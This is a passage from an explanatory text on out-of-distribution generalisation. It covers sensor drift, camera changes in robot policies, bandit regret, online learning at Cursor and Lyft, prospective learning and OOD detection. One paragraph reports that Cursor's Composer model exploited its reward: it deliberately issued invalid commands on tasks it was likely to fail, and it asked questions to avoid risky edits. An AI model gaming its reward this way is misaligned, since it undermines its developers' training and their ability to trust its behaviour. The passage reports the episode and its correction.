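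But an agent that knows the population may not know which partner it is playing with. In the lever game, a population of self-play agents covers all nine 1-point levers. The best reply to that population is to pull any one of them, which earns 0.11 on average. Training with the population would never teach an agent to pull the 0.9 lever, because none of its members do. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi, but it did not produce high cross-play scores. They later concluded that it was bound to fail in games like this one.

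It is also difficult to train an agent with partners that cover all the codes it might meet. In two-player Hanabi there are ten possible hints and ten ways to play or discard a card, so there are about 3.6 million one-to-one codes matching hints to actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) uses populations of 2 to 15 agents in its five-player Hanabi experiments. An agent can cope with unfamiliar codes if it learns to infer them from play, but it needs time to watch its partner, and mistakes in Hanabi can lose the game.

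An opponent that searches for weaknesses is not a random draw from any population. In the nine rounds of Go training, each new attacker could search for weaknesses that the defender's growing collection of past attackers had missed.

In matching pennies, a matcher that trains with opponents who favour heads and opponents who favour tails could learn to show whichever side its opponent showed most often in the last five rounds. It would win about 63% of the time against an opponent who shows one side 70% of the time, and would recover within a few rounds if the favoured side changed. But an opponent who works out this rule can predict the matcher's every move and win every round.

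## Changes in the learner's sensors

A scratched lens or a camera that slips on its mount can change the wildlife robot's data, even if the animals, the robot's policy and every other agent stay the same.

### Observation functions

An observation function describes a sensor by linking the state of the world *s* to the observation *o* that the learner receives. For a noisy sensor, it is a set of probabilities $P_c(o\mid s)$, where *c* is the sensor's condition. The distribution of observations is then

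$$P(o)=\sum_s P(s)\,P_c(o\mid s)$$

The first factor, *P(s)*, depends on the world, and the second depends on the sensor. A change in the sensor's condition can therefore change the learner's input distribution even if *P(s)* stays the same.

Under a covariate shift, each input keeps its label. This is often not true when a sensor changes, because a reading that used to come from one state of the world now comes from another.

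### An alarm that goes off late

Suppose a gas alarm should go off when the true level *v* exceeds 50. The sensor's reading is *kv*, where *k* is its gain. The gain is 1.0 at installation, so the alarm is set to go off at readings above 50. As the sensor ages, the gain falls to 0.8, and the alarm then goes off only when the true level exceeds 50/0.8 = 62.5.

If gas levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the alarm misses a quarter of the dangerous cases. If they never exceed 60, it never goes off. It also gives no false alarms, so the staff may not notice that anything is wrong.

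One way to repair this is to recalibrate the sensor against a known reference. The staff expose the sensor to a sample with a level of 40 and see a reading of 32. They conclude that the gain is 0.8 and lower the threshold to 40.

The other is to use a feature that does not depend on the gain. Suppose a second channel with the same gain measures a background gas whose level is always 100. The ratio of the two readings is *kv*/(100*k*) = *v*/100 whatever the gain is, so the alarm can go off when the ratio exceeds 0.5. The table gives the true level at which each version of the alarm goes off, which should be 50.

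| What has changed | No repair | Recalibrated with one reference | Ratio of two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gains fall to 0.8 | 62.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Both gains fall to 0.8, and every reading is 5 too high | 56.3 | 51.6 | 46.9 |
| Only the first channel's gain falls to 0.8 | 62.5 | 50 | 62.5 |
| The background gas rises to 125 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Both gains fall to 0.8, then to 0.6 after recalibration | 83.3 | 66.7 | 50 |

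One reference sample is not enough to distinguish a change of gain from a constant error. In the second row, the sensor reads 37 for the reference sample, which looks like a gain of 0.925. A second reference sample would distinguish the two, but any recalibration goes out of date if the sensor keeps drifting.

The ratio needs no reference sample because the background gas serves as a permanent one. It therefore fails when the background gas changes or when the two channels drift apart. It also discards the absolute level, so the alarm does not sound if the levels of both gases double together.

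Neither repair can restore information that the sensor no longer provides. If the aged sensor cannot show more than 35, every level above 43.75 gives the same reading.

### A changed sensor or a changed world

Suppose the alarm's readings all fall by 20%. Either the gain has dropped to 0.8, or there is 20% less gas. The distribution of readings is the same in both cases, but a reading of 45 means a dangerous level of 56.25 if the gain has dropped and a safe level of 45 if there is less gas. As in Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility proof, an alarm that receives only the readings has to treat the two cases alike, so it is wrong in one of them.

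Background knowledge can make one explanation more likely. If the reading from one of ten sensors drops suddenly and its neighbours' readings do not, a fault is the better guess. But this guess assumes that the gas spreads evenly and that the neighbours have not developed the same fault.

A reference sample shows whether the sensor or the environment has changed, and sometimes an action does too. When the wildlife robot sees a dark spot, it can turn its camera. The spot will stay in the same place in the picture if it is on the lens, and move with the scenery if it is in the landscape. Similarly, an agent can test its gas sensor by releasing 10 units of gas. The reading will rise by 8 if the gain has fallen to 0.8, and by 10 if it is still 1.0.

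However, the agent has to know what its action does. If a worn valve releases only 8 units, a perfect sensor also shows a rise of 8. Every such test relies on something the agent assumes has not changed.

### Gas sensors and tissue slides

Real sensors rarely change by a single factor. In 2012, Alexander Vergara and colleagues published recordings from 16 chemical sensors measuring six gases over three years. Classifiers trained on the early months became less accurate on later ones. The team recovered some of the lost accuracy by combining classifiers trained on different periods. This is a form of recalibration, since it needs samples of known gases from each period.

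Medical images can change because hospitals prepare and photograph their samples differently. Camelyon17, one of the datasets in *WILDS* (2020), contains small pictures of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether the centre of each picture contains a tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021), the training set has 302,436 pictures from three hospitals, and the main test set has 85,054 from another. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the main difference between hospitals is how they stain the tissue. If so, staining is part of the observation function, along with the microscope and the camera.

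*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the standard ERM baseline and found that it still loses accuracy at new hospitals. The network correctly classified 96.6% of held-back pictures from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% at one unseen hospital and 67.3% at the other. Half of the pictures show tumours, so guessing would give 50%.

Changed staining probably does not explain the whole drop. The held-back pictures come from the same 30 slides as the training pictures, so familiarity with the patients also raises the 96.6% figure. The patients may differ between hospitals, which would be a change in the world. With only ten slides per hospital, a few unusual ones could affect the results.

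As in the alarm example, there are two possible repairs. A laboratory could adjust the colours of new pictures to match the old ones, or a network could learn features that do not depend on the stain. *WILDS* suggests that training on data from several hospitals gives a model the chance to learn such features, but three hospitals were not enough for this baseline. Features that did not depend on colour at all might also leave out useful information, because the stain is used to make parts of the cell visible.

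### Robots with moved cameras

A simulation can change the camera and nothing else. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to 10,030 tasks with seven kinds of change. The policies tested are mostly vision-language-action models, which receive camera images, a written instruction and often the arm's position, and output movements. The camera changes move the camera up to twice as far away, shift it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. None of these affects which movements are right. *LIBERO-Plus* also changes the arm's starting position, which is a change in the world rather than the sensor, because the arm then has to move differently.

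The strongest models of the time did much worse when the camera or the starting position changed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks, 56.4% of those with a changed camera and 31.9% of those with a new starting position. For another model, π0, the figures were 94.2%, 13.8% and 6.0%.

*ZimaBlue* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) report that newer models do much better. In the table, "standard" means that the model's LIBERO training included only the original tasks, so the test is zero-shot. "Varied" means that it also trained on tasks changed in the same ways as the test. The OpenVLA-OFT rows are for a version trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

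| Policy | Training tasks | Success with changed camera | Success with new starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | Standard | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | Varied | 92.8% | 30.3% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 (2026) | Standard | 83.1% | 55.1% |
| OVOA-VLA (2026) | Standard | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| ZimaBlue (2026) | Standard | 58.1% | 88.9% |
| ZimaBlue (2026) | Varied | 95.4% | 81.1% |

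Varied training nearly solves the camera problem, though the test is then no longer out of distribution in the same sense. It helps much less with new starting positions, and ZimaBlue got worse at them. This may be because a network can learn to ignore the viewpoint but has to learn new movements for a new starting position. Fei and colleagues also found that models did much worse when the target object had moved, which suggests they had partly memorised positions.

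Small differences between models' scores mean little, because each team trains and tests its own versions of them. With a changed camera, Liu and colleagues report a 66.2% success rate for π0.5, a successor to π0, while Wu and colleagues report 78.4%.

LIBERO-Plus also makes the camera problem look easier than it is. *ViewDreamer* (2026) points out that the benchmark moves only the camera that watches the scene. Many robots have a second camera on the wrist, which the benchmark leaves unchanged, so the policy can still rely on it. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded only 10.4% of the time when the scene camera changed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view in its experiments, since a policy could otherwise use it to compensate for its weakness to changes in the scene camera.

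The latest policies are still very sensitive to the camera on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares three policies that succeed in 91% to 92% of the original two-armed tasks but only 19% to 30% of those with a changed camera. π0.5 succeeds in only 78.4% of the original tasks but 45.6% of those with a changed camera, so the best policy in familiar conditions was not the best with a changed sensor.

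Position sensors can matter as much as cameras. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), increasing noise in the gripper position reading cut the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 policy from 59.5% to 33.5% and then to 16.5%. Increasing noise in the joint readings had little effect, and the success rate stayed between 60% and 66%.

Liu and colleagues use the geometry of the cameras to reduce this sensitivity. Moving the gripper 10 cm forwards from the robot's point of view might be moving it 10 cm to the left from the camera's. If *R* is the rotation between the two sets of axes, then

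$$\Delta p_{\text{camera}}=R\,\Delta p_{\text{robot}}$$

OVOA-VLA, a model by Liu and colleagues, learns to predict each movement in the axes of every camera as well as in the robot's own, so its designers must know where the training cameras were. On a real arm, a version of the model succeeded 58.3% of the time on three tasks with spatial changes, compared with 28.3% for π0.5. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier method, AnyCamVLA, which is closer to recalibration because it converts images from a new camera towards the training viewpoint without changing the policy.

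### Sensors and motors added or removed

In all these cases, the learner still receives the same kind of input. If someone adds a sensor, however, a policy that takes two numbers receives three. The new observations are outside the set on which the training distribution was defined, not just outside its support, so the policy has no output for them.

In *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement*, Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel (2020) call an agent's list of inputs and outputs its signature. Their example is a robot that follows its owner. Its rear camera may break, one of its tracks may jam, or the owner may plug in an infrared sensor or a new engine. The task stays the same, but the agent is "undefined" under the new signature, so the usual solution is to restart learning.

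They tested an alternative with small neural networks and artificial data. The network first learned from one input. They then added a second input, kept the old weights and set the new ones to zero, so the new input had no effect at first and training could gradually make use of it. When they removed an input, they deleted its weights and kept the rest. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

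On average, keeping the old weights worked better than starting again. This was true even when the first input had been useless for the task, perhaps because the network had learned to ignore it. Both approaches failed when the task required the removed input and the other input did not duplicate it. The experiment used supervised learning, so it does not show how well the method works for an agent whose actions affect its data.

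Designers can also plan for a changing interface by giving the policy a fixed number of input slots. The input then keeps its shape when a camera is missing, so the change is an ordinary shift. In *X-World*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a robot policy with slots for three cameras. When a training recording had fewer, they filled the empty slots with noisy copies of a real view and stopped the network from mixing the copies with the originals. The same trained policy succeeded 40% of the time with one camera, 55% with two and 80% with three. *X-World* does not report the number of trials, so these figures are only a rough guide.

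X-World's policy accepts different numbers of cameras, but this did not make it robust to cameras being moved. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 76.5% overall, above OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%, but with a changed camera it scored 52.6%, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 56.4%. The policy also has slots for only three cameras, so it could not take input from a fourth.

Finn's *Tackling Distribution Shift through Pessimism, Adaptation, and Anticipation* describes preparing an agent for lost motors by training it to find several different ways of doing the same task. If some of its joints stop working, the agent tries each way and keeps the one that works best. This is adaptation, since the agent needs a few attempts with the damaged body. The method works only if the damage leaves at least one of the old solutions usable, so it fails if they all depend on a broken joint.

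## Whether fast adaptation can replace generalisation

A damaged robot can recover without a policy that already suits its new body, as long as it can try a few ways of doing a task, get a signal of how well each one went, and keep the best. If every agent could recover like this, OOD generalisation would only save time, because an agent could do badly after each change and then catch up.

### The argument for generalisation

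The argument that an embedded agent needs OOD generalisation has three premises:

1. The data will change.
2. The agent will have to act in a new situation before it has any feedback there.
3. Some errors are costly or impossible to undo.

When all three premises hold in the same situation, adaptation comes too late, so the agent has to do acceptably well at its first attempt, on data from outside the training distribution. However, an agent can safely learn from its mistakes if its new situations are all harmless and its dangerous situations are all familiar.

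Each premise fails in some cases. The first fails, or stops mattering, for the checkers program that provably plays perfectly. A new opponent may lead it into positions it has never played, but no opponent can beat it. The second fails when an agent can get feedback before its actions have consequences. For example, staff can test a gas alarm with a reference sample before putting it back into service. The third fails for Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, because a wrong suggestion only briefly distracts the programmer.

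Where errors are fatal, small risks add up quickly. Suppose the wildlife robot has a 1% chance of driving into a ravine on each new kind of terrain. Its chance of surviving 100 kinds of terrain is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A robot destroyed by the fall can't learn from it, although a fleet of robots that share their data could.

Research on adaptation often leaves out these losses. Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, note that an agent learning in deployment meets each situation only once, so it has to explore there and accept low rewards for a while. In their simplest example, a trap appears on the shortest path across a grid. The agent loses 10 points if it steps into the trap and 5 if it takes the whole detour. An agent that learns only from its rewards has to step into the trap to discover the penalty.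 The researchers rate agents only after a grace period in which losses from exploration don't count. This is reasonable for studying long-run performance, but it excludes the losses described in the second and third premises.

### The price of tracking

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) worked out how much an agent loses when it relies on adaptation alone. Their agent is a gambler who chooses one of *K* slot machines at each of *T* steps and sees only that machine's reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each machine's average reward can drift or jump.

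Write $\mu_t^*$ for the highest average reward available at step *t*, and $\mu_t^{\pi}$ for the average reward of the machine that the gambler's policy π chooses. The dynamic regret is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t^*-\mu_t^{\pi}\big)$$

The comparison is with an oracle that always knows which machine is currently best. This is a much stricter standard than the best single machine for the whole period. In an example from *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013), the costs change once, halfway through, and the best single action has a cost 0.25 higher per step than the oracle's choices.

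The variation budget $V_T$ limits how much the averages can change in total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{k}\big|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\big|\;\le\;V_T$$

Besbes and colleagues proved that no policy can guarantee a dynamic regret that grows more slowly than

$$(K\,V_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

and gave a policy that achieves this rate, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of *K*. Dividing by *T* gives an average loss per step of about $(K V_T/T)^{1/3}$. If the total amount of change is fixed, this falls towards zero as *T* grows. If change continues at 0.001 per step, however, $V_T/T$ stays at 0.001, and its cube root is 0.1. Leaving out *K* and the other constants, the gambler goes on losing about 0.1 per step relative to the oracle, however long the game lasts. Because of the cube root, change has to slow down by a factor of eight to halve the loss.

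A simple case shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose one machine pays out 50% of the time and another 60%, with the better machine chosen at random every 100 steps. Each swap changes a machine's payout rate by 0.1, so the rate changes by at most 0.001 per step on average. After 50 tries of each machine, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the true difference. The better machine may therefore change before the gambler can identify it.

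The gambler also has to decide how much to remember. Old observations reduce the effect of chance but may describe machines that have since changed. One simple solution in the 2013 paper is to take an algorithm designed to do nearly as well as the best single action, even when payouts change at every step, and restart it at regular intervals. With 0.001 of change per step, the best interval is on the order of 100 steps. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) proves that an algorithm can reach the corresponding rate without knowing the budget beforehand in a related problem, where the agent chooses a point instead of a machine.

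These guarantees cover the worst pattern of change within the budget, so an agent that can exploit a regularity may do much better. They also assume that the third premise is false, since no mistake loses more than one point, every machine remains available, and feedback arrives immediately after each choice.

Neural networks can fail to keep up with changes in their environment even while they are still learning. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, as they continued to learn. PPO recovered when the rewards changed gradually, but DQN did not. Both failed to adapt to severe changes in the observations. PPO became much more robust when the agent received a bonus for exploring places where its predictions had become inaccurate.

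### Code completion and taxi matching

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent should never stop learning if it cannot reach the best policy and still receives a trustworthy reward. They give Cursor Tab and the taxi service Lyft as commercial examples.

Cursor Tab learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, a suggestion earns on average

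$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make it only when *p* is above 25%.

The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Suppose it needs one two-hour round of release and data collection to learn about a change in a popular code library. It would be out of date about 0.3% of the time if such changes came once a month, and half the time if they came every four hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request barely changed. The improvement came from withholding bad suggestions. The comparison also does not measure the value of continuing to learn, because it does not compare a model that keeps updating with a copy that stopped.

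In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In tests on users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The developers had discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The developers noticed and corrected both problems. They also test each version before release, which limits the harm an update can do, although these tests can only check for failures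 that somebody anticipated. Feedback usually arrives within an hour, but the developers expect it to become rarer as the model takes on longer tasks, which would make the second premise hold more often.

Lyft's system assigns drivers to passengers. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that it estimates *V(s)*, the amount a driver in a given place at a given time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After a trip from *s* to *s′* with fare *r*, the simplest form of the update is

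$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma^{d}\,V(s')-V(s)\big)$$

Here *d* is the length of the trip, γ discounts later earnings and α sets the speed of learning. If a driver's current position is estimated to be worth $200 and a $20 trip leads to a place worth $230, the outcome is worth $50 more than the estimate, ignoring the discount. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to $205.

Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off for blocks of time in each region. Splitting passengers into two groups would not have worked, because moving drivers for one group affects the other. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13% and passenger cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

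The older method used for comparison ignored drivers' future earnings, so part of the gain must come from looking ahead, and the experiment cannot separate this from the gain from constant updating. Miami provides more direct evidence for updating. The estimated value of a driver there was close to the previous week's until New Year's Eve, then rose above it, and returned a few days later. An estimate frozen a week earlier would have been too low during the holiday.

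Even this system generalises, because it has to estimate for many combinations of place and time that have no recent trips. Lyft builds each estimate from components that neighbouring zones and similar times share, so a trip from one street also changes the estimate for the next street, where no driver has been. Without shared components, the system would have to learn about every street separately and would adapt far more slowly.

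Both companies adapt in deployment, in settings where a single error does little harm and feedback is plentiful. Azagirre and colleagues remark that online reinforcement learning was still mostly limited to games, simulations and relatively low-risk applications. The two cases give good evidence that adaptation works when the third premise fails, but little evidence about whether it works when that premise holds.

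### Change that follows a timetable

New Year's Eve comes on the same date every year, so a system could raise its estimates beforehand instead of waiting until there are too few drivers. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of anticipation. Its learner uses data up to the present to choose a sequence of predictors, one for each future time, with the aim of minimising average future loss.

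In one example, the learner predicts a label that is 0 or 1. The label is 1 with probability 20% at odd steps and 80% at even steps.

| Learner | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| Always predicts the same label | 50% |
| Predicts the label it saw last | 68% |
| Uses one rule for odd steps and another for even steps | 20% |

The learner in the middle row adapts as fast as possible but does worse than guessing, because its information is always one step old. The variation budget does not guarantee a low error either. The chance of a 1 changes by 0.6 at every step, so the budget grows in proportion to time and the bound of Besbes and colleagues allows a constant loss. But because the change is perfectly regular, a learner that takes account of time reaches the lowest possible error. De Silva and colleagues found that this holds even if the learner does not know at first that the distribution changes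 at every step, though it then needs more data.

Their general method, prospective ERM, is ordinary ERM with time *t* as an extra input. The network receives *t* as the values of sin(π*t*/*i*) and cos(π*t*/*i*) for *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first cosine is 1 at even steps and −1 at odd ones, which is all the example requires. They prove that the method approaches the lowest possible risk if the sequences of predictors it can choose from include good ones and past losses become a reliable guide to future losses.

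The researchers also tested prospective ERM on pictures of digits and objects, where the set of classes and the meaning of the labels changed every ten steps in a cycle of four tasks. Its error approached the lowest possible level, while three standard methods did far worse. For each standard method, the researchers applied the single predictor it had learned so far to all future data. This is a fair test of anticipation but not of continued adaptation, since the methods could not keep learning during the test. In a simpler task where the labels reversed every 20 steps, the error of many of the adaptive methods jumped at each reversal.

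Random change limits how well a learner can anticipate the future. In another of their examples, the label switches with probability 90% at every step. The next label is easy to predict from the present one, but labels far in the future can be predicted little better than chance. If all future steps count equally, no learner can get its error below 50%. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, the lowest possible error is 35.7%.

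Later work applies prospective learning to agents that act. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) uses a foraging task on a line, where two locations follow the same timetable half a cycle apart. Because the agent has to walk between them, it benefits from leaving before the change. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) reports preliminary results that are competitive with reinforcement learning.

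Prospective learning is better described as a form of OOD generalisation than as a substitute for it. Future times lie outside the support of past ones, so the learner has to assume that the old pattern will continue. A rule that the label alternates until 2030 and then stops fits the past data as well as a rule that it always alternates, just as "grue" fits the observed emeralds as well as "green". A learner that encodes time as waves is assuming that patterns repeat.

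### Training in many simulated worlds

Another way to prepare for change is to train on so much variety that little remains new. Domain randomisation does this in simulation. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws properties such as friction, mass and lighting at random, and the policy must work under those conditions. The designers hope the real world will resemble one of the simulated ones.

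Suppose the wildlife robot drives at 5 metres per second and has to stop before a ravine. Its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction of the ground. In training, μ varies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the robot needs between 1.6 and 3.2 metres. A policy that cannot sense the friction learns to brake 3.2 metres from the edge everywhere. This is safe throughout the training range, at the price of braking twice as early as necessary on the best ground.

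On wet mud with a friction of 0.1, the robot needs 12.7 metres to stop and slides over the edge. The designers could have widened the range of friction used in training, but a robot that always brakes 12.7 metres early would be slow and might never get near a waterhole. They could also have missed a property. If the real brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and the simulated ones respond at once, the robot travels a metre further than expected, whatever friction it trained on. Behdin and colleagues list such delays among the usual differences between simulation and reality, along with wear, lighting and sensor noise.

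In robot-arm experiments on LIBERO-Plus, training on varied data nearly solved the problem of moved cameras but helped much less with new starting positions. Such training can therefore leave a large performance gap even on the kinds of change it includes.

Behdin and colleagues object that domain randomisation still assumes that a finite training phase can cover the differences between training and deployment. They regard broad training as a complement to learning in deployment. Training that generalises well can reduce the adaptation needed to a practical amount. In one of their examples, better transfer from simulation reduced the number of real attempts a robot needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000.

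### Adapting without changing parameters

A robot with a memory could tap its brakes well before the ravine, measure how much it slows down and then choose its braking point. Training in random worlds encourages this behaviour, because a policy that identifies its world gets more reward than one that acts the same way in all of them. Large language models do something similar when they learn a new task from examples in a prompt. This is called in-context learning, and the model adapts to what it has just observed without changing its parameters.

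In-context learning is fast, but the method of adapting comes from training and may not suit a new kind of change. In the example of the button and hidden switch, the agent that pressed until it lost, then tried again ten steps later, did well when the switch had a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The table shows its average points per step at other flip rates, alongside those of a rule of the same simple kind suited to each rate.

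| Chance of a flip at each step | Press until it loses, try again ten steps later | A rule that suits the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 90% | −0.05 | 0.36 |

At a 90% flip rate, a good rule is to skip one step after a win and press again immediately after a loss. The original agent does the opposite and loses points, even though the switch is quite predictable. It adapts in every row, but it learned to adapt to a world where things stay the same for a while. An agent trained with many flip rates could learn to estimate the rate first. It would then cope with more worlds, but it might still fail if the switch followed a timetable.

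Language models can fail in a similar way. In Hayler and colleagues' games, a text against arbitrary conventions kept the models from forming useful ones. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context learning can count as continual learning in principle, but they consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its past actions caused a reward.

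Test-time adaptation is a related approach that does change some parameters, typically using only the unlabelled inputs that a model receives in deployment. It depends on an assumption about what has changed. Suppose a gas alarm is set to go off at a reading of 50, its readings all fall by 20%, and the system rescales them to restore their old average. This repairs the alarm if the sensor has aged, but if there is less gas, the alarm will now go off at a true level of 40.

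### Detecting novelty and abstaining

An agent that cannot handle a new situation might recognise it and stop, or ask a person. Cursor Tab does a mild version of this when it shows no suggestion, but it learned when to do so from millions of rejected suggestions. An OOD detector has a harder task because it trains only on familiar data, with no examples of what it should reject.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, define the detector's risk as

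$$R=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

Here α is the share of novel inputs in deployment, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the chance of rejecting a familiar input and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the chance of accepting a novel one. When familiar and novel inputs overlap, no detector can be perfect. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible to learn even under fairly strict assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened one of these results by showing that, even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap and the detector can be any function, no learning method works for every such pair of distributions.

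Novel inputs are hard to detect. For example, if a learner has seen a thousand of the million points on a line, an unseen point between two seen ones may be novel, or it may be familiar but not have come up yet. A detector that rejects every unseen point will reject nearly all familiar inputs, while one that accepts every point between seen ones may accept every novel input.

Further assumptions make detection possible. Suppose every novel input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Smooth probability densities can also make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors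 work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. A detector therefore relies on an assumption about data it has never seen, just as a predictor does.

False alarms are also a problem when novelty is rare. Suppose 1% of the robot's photos are novel, and its detector flags 95% of novel photos and 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 photos, it flags 95 novel ones and 495 familiar ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. The detector may also become less accurate as the agent adapts. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, warn that methods for preserving old knowledge during continual learning can significantly alter the internal representations that detectors use.

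Abstaining also requires a safe alternative. A classifier can leave an unusual photo for a person to label, but a robot already sliding towards the ravine has no such option because it cannot stop. If a change is permanent, such as the camera fault that turned one pixel white, an agent that abstains whenever its input is unfamiliar will abstain on every input from then on.

### What adaptation cannot supply

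The first premise holds for most agents that act in the world for long, but on its own it only supports continuing to learn. When mistakes do little harm and feedback is quick, adaptation is a good solution, and often a better one than trying to foresee everything. The argument for OOD generalisation requires both the second and third premises, and it applies only when the agent has no safe way to test or abstain. These conditions limit the argument to fewer situations, but they include some of the most important ones. For example, a robot that reaches wet mud for the first time at full speed, close to a ravine, has to get its first response roughly right.

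The robot only has to avoid disaster on mud for long enough to learn a better policy, and slowing down on any ground that looks unfamiliar might be enough. This rule still has to work on ground that was missing from training, so it requires OOD generalisation, but of a much less demanding kind than low regret in every new domain.

Adaptation always depends on some generalisation, since every adaptive method assumes something about data it has not seen, but that assumption can be weak. The gambler who restarts every 100 steps assumes only that the next few steps will resemble the last few, which is not strong OOD generalisation. Stronger assumptions make adapting easier, as they did for Lyft's shared estimates and the robot that learned to grasp from 5,000 attempts. An agent that generalises well still has reason to adapt, because no training phase can reveal which way a hidden switch will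 point next year.

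## How out-of-distribution generalisation differs from continual and lifelong learning

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, means learning from a sequence of changing data with no end point. Like OOD generalisation, it addresses changing data, but a learner can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose the wildlife robot moves to a new reserve every month and learns to recognise the animals there within a week. It is a good continual learner, even if it misidentifies the animals in most of its photos during that week. A classifier with frozen parameters that worked in every reserve from the first day would generalise out of distribution without continual learning.

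### Agents that never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. To say what "stop learning" means for any agent, whatever is inside it, they treat an agent as a function λ that turns the history of actions and observations into probabilities for the next action. They then choose a basis, which is a set of simpler agents. For a neural network, the basis might contain one fixed policy for each setting of the parameters. A learning rule σ picks a member of the basis after every history *h*, as gradient descent does when it updates the parameters, and the agent acts as that member would:

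$$\lambda(h)=\sigma(h)(h)$$

The agent reaches the basis if there is some possible history *h* after which it behaves like a single member $\lambda_B$ forever:

$$\lambda(hh')=\lambda_B(hh')\quad\text{for every possible continuation } h'$$

An agent's search ends when it reaches the basis. A continual learner is an agent that never reaches it, and the problem is continual if all the best agents are continual learners.

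In the button and hidden switch example, suppose the basis contains two agents, one that always presses the button and one that never does. An agent that presses until it loses, then tries again ten steps later, alternates between these two behaviours forever and earns 0.43 points per step. An agent that settled on either behaviour would average zero points per step from then on. The best agents therefore never settle, which makes the problem continual.

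Abel and colleagues ran a similar test with ten small grid worlds that differed in their walls and rewards. At each step, the world had a 0.1% chance of switching to another, and the agent could not see which one was active. An agent that kept learning at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising.

The definition also covers classifiers if each photo's true label arrives one step later. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier alternates between long stays in two places, one like its training photos and one like its deployment photos. The best fixed rule uses shape and is wrong 15% of the time. An agent that predicts the animal the background suggests in one place and the opposite in the other is wrong 7.5% of the time on average, apart from some extra errors after each move. The problem is therefore continual relative to a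 basis of fixed classifiers, even though the shape rule generalises to both places. If the background carried no information in either place, no agent could beat the shape rule, and the best agents could stop learning. A rule that generalises to every environment makes continual learning unnecessary only if no other rule does better in any of them.

### The choice of basis

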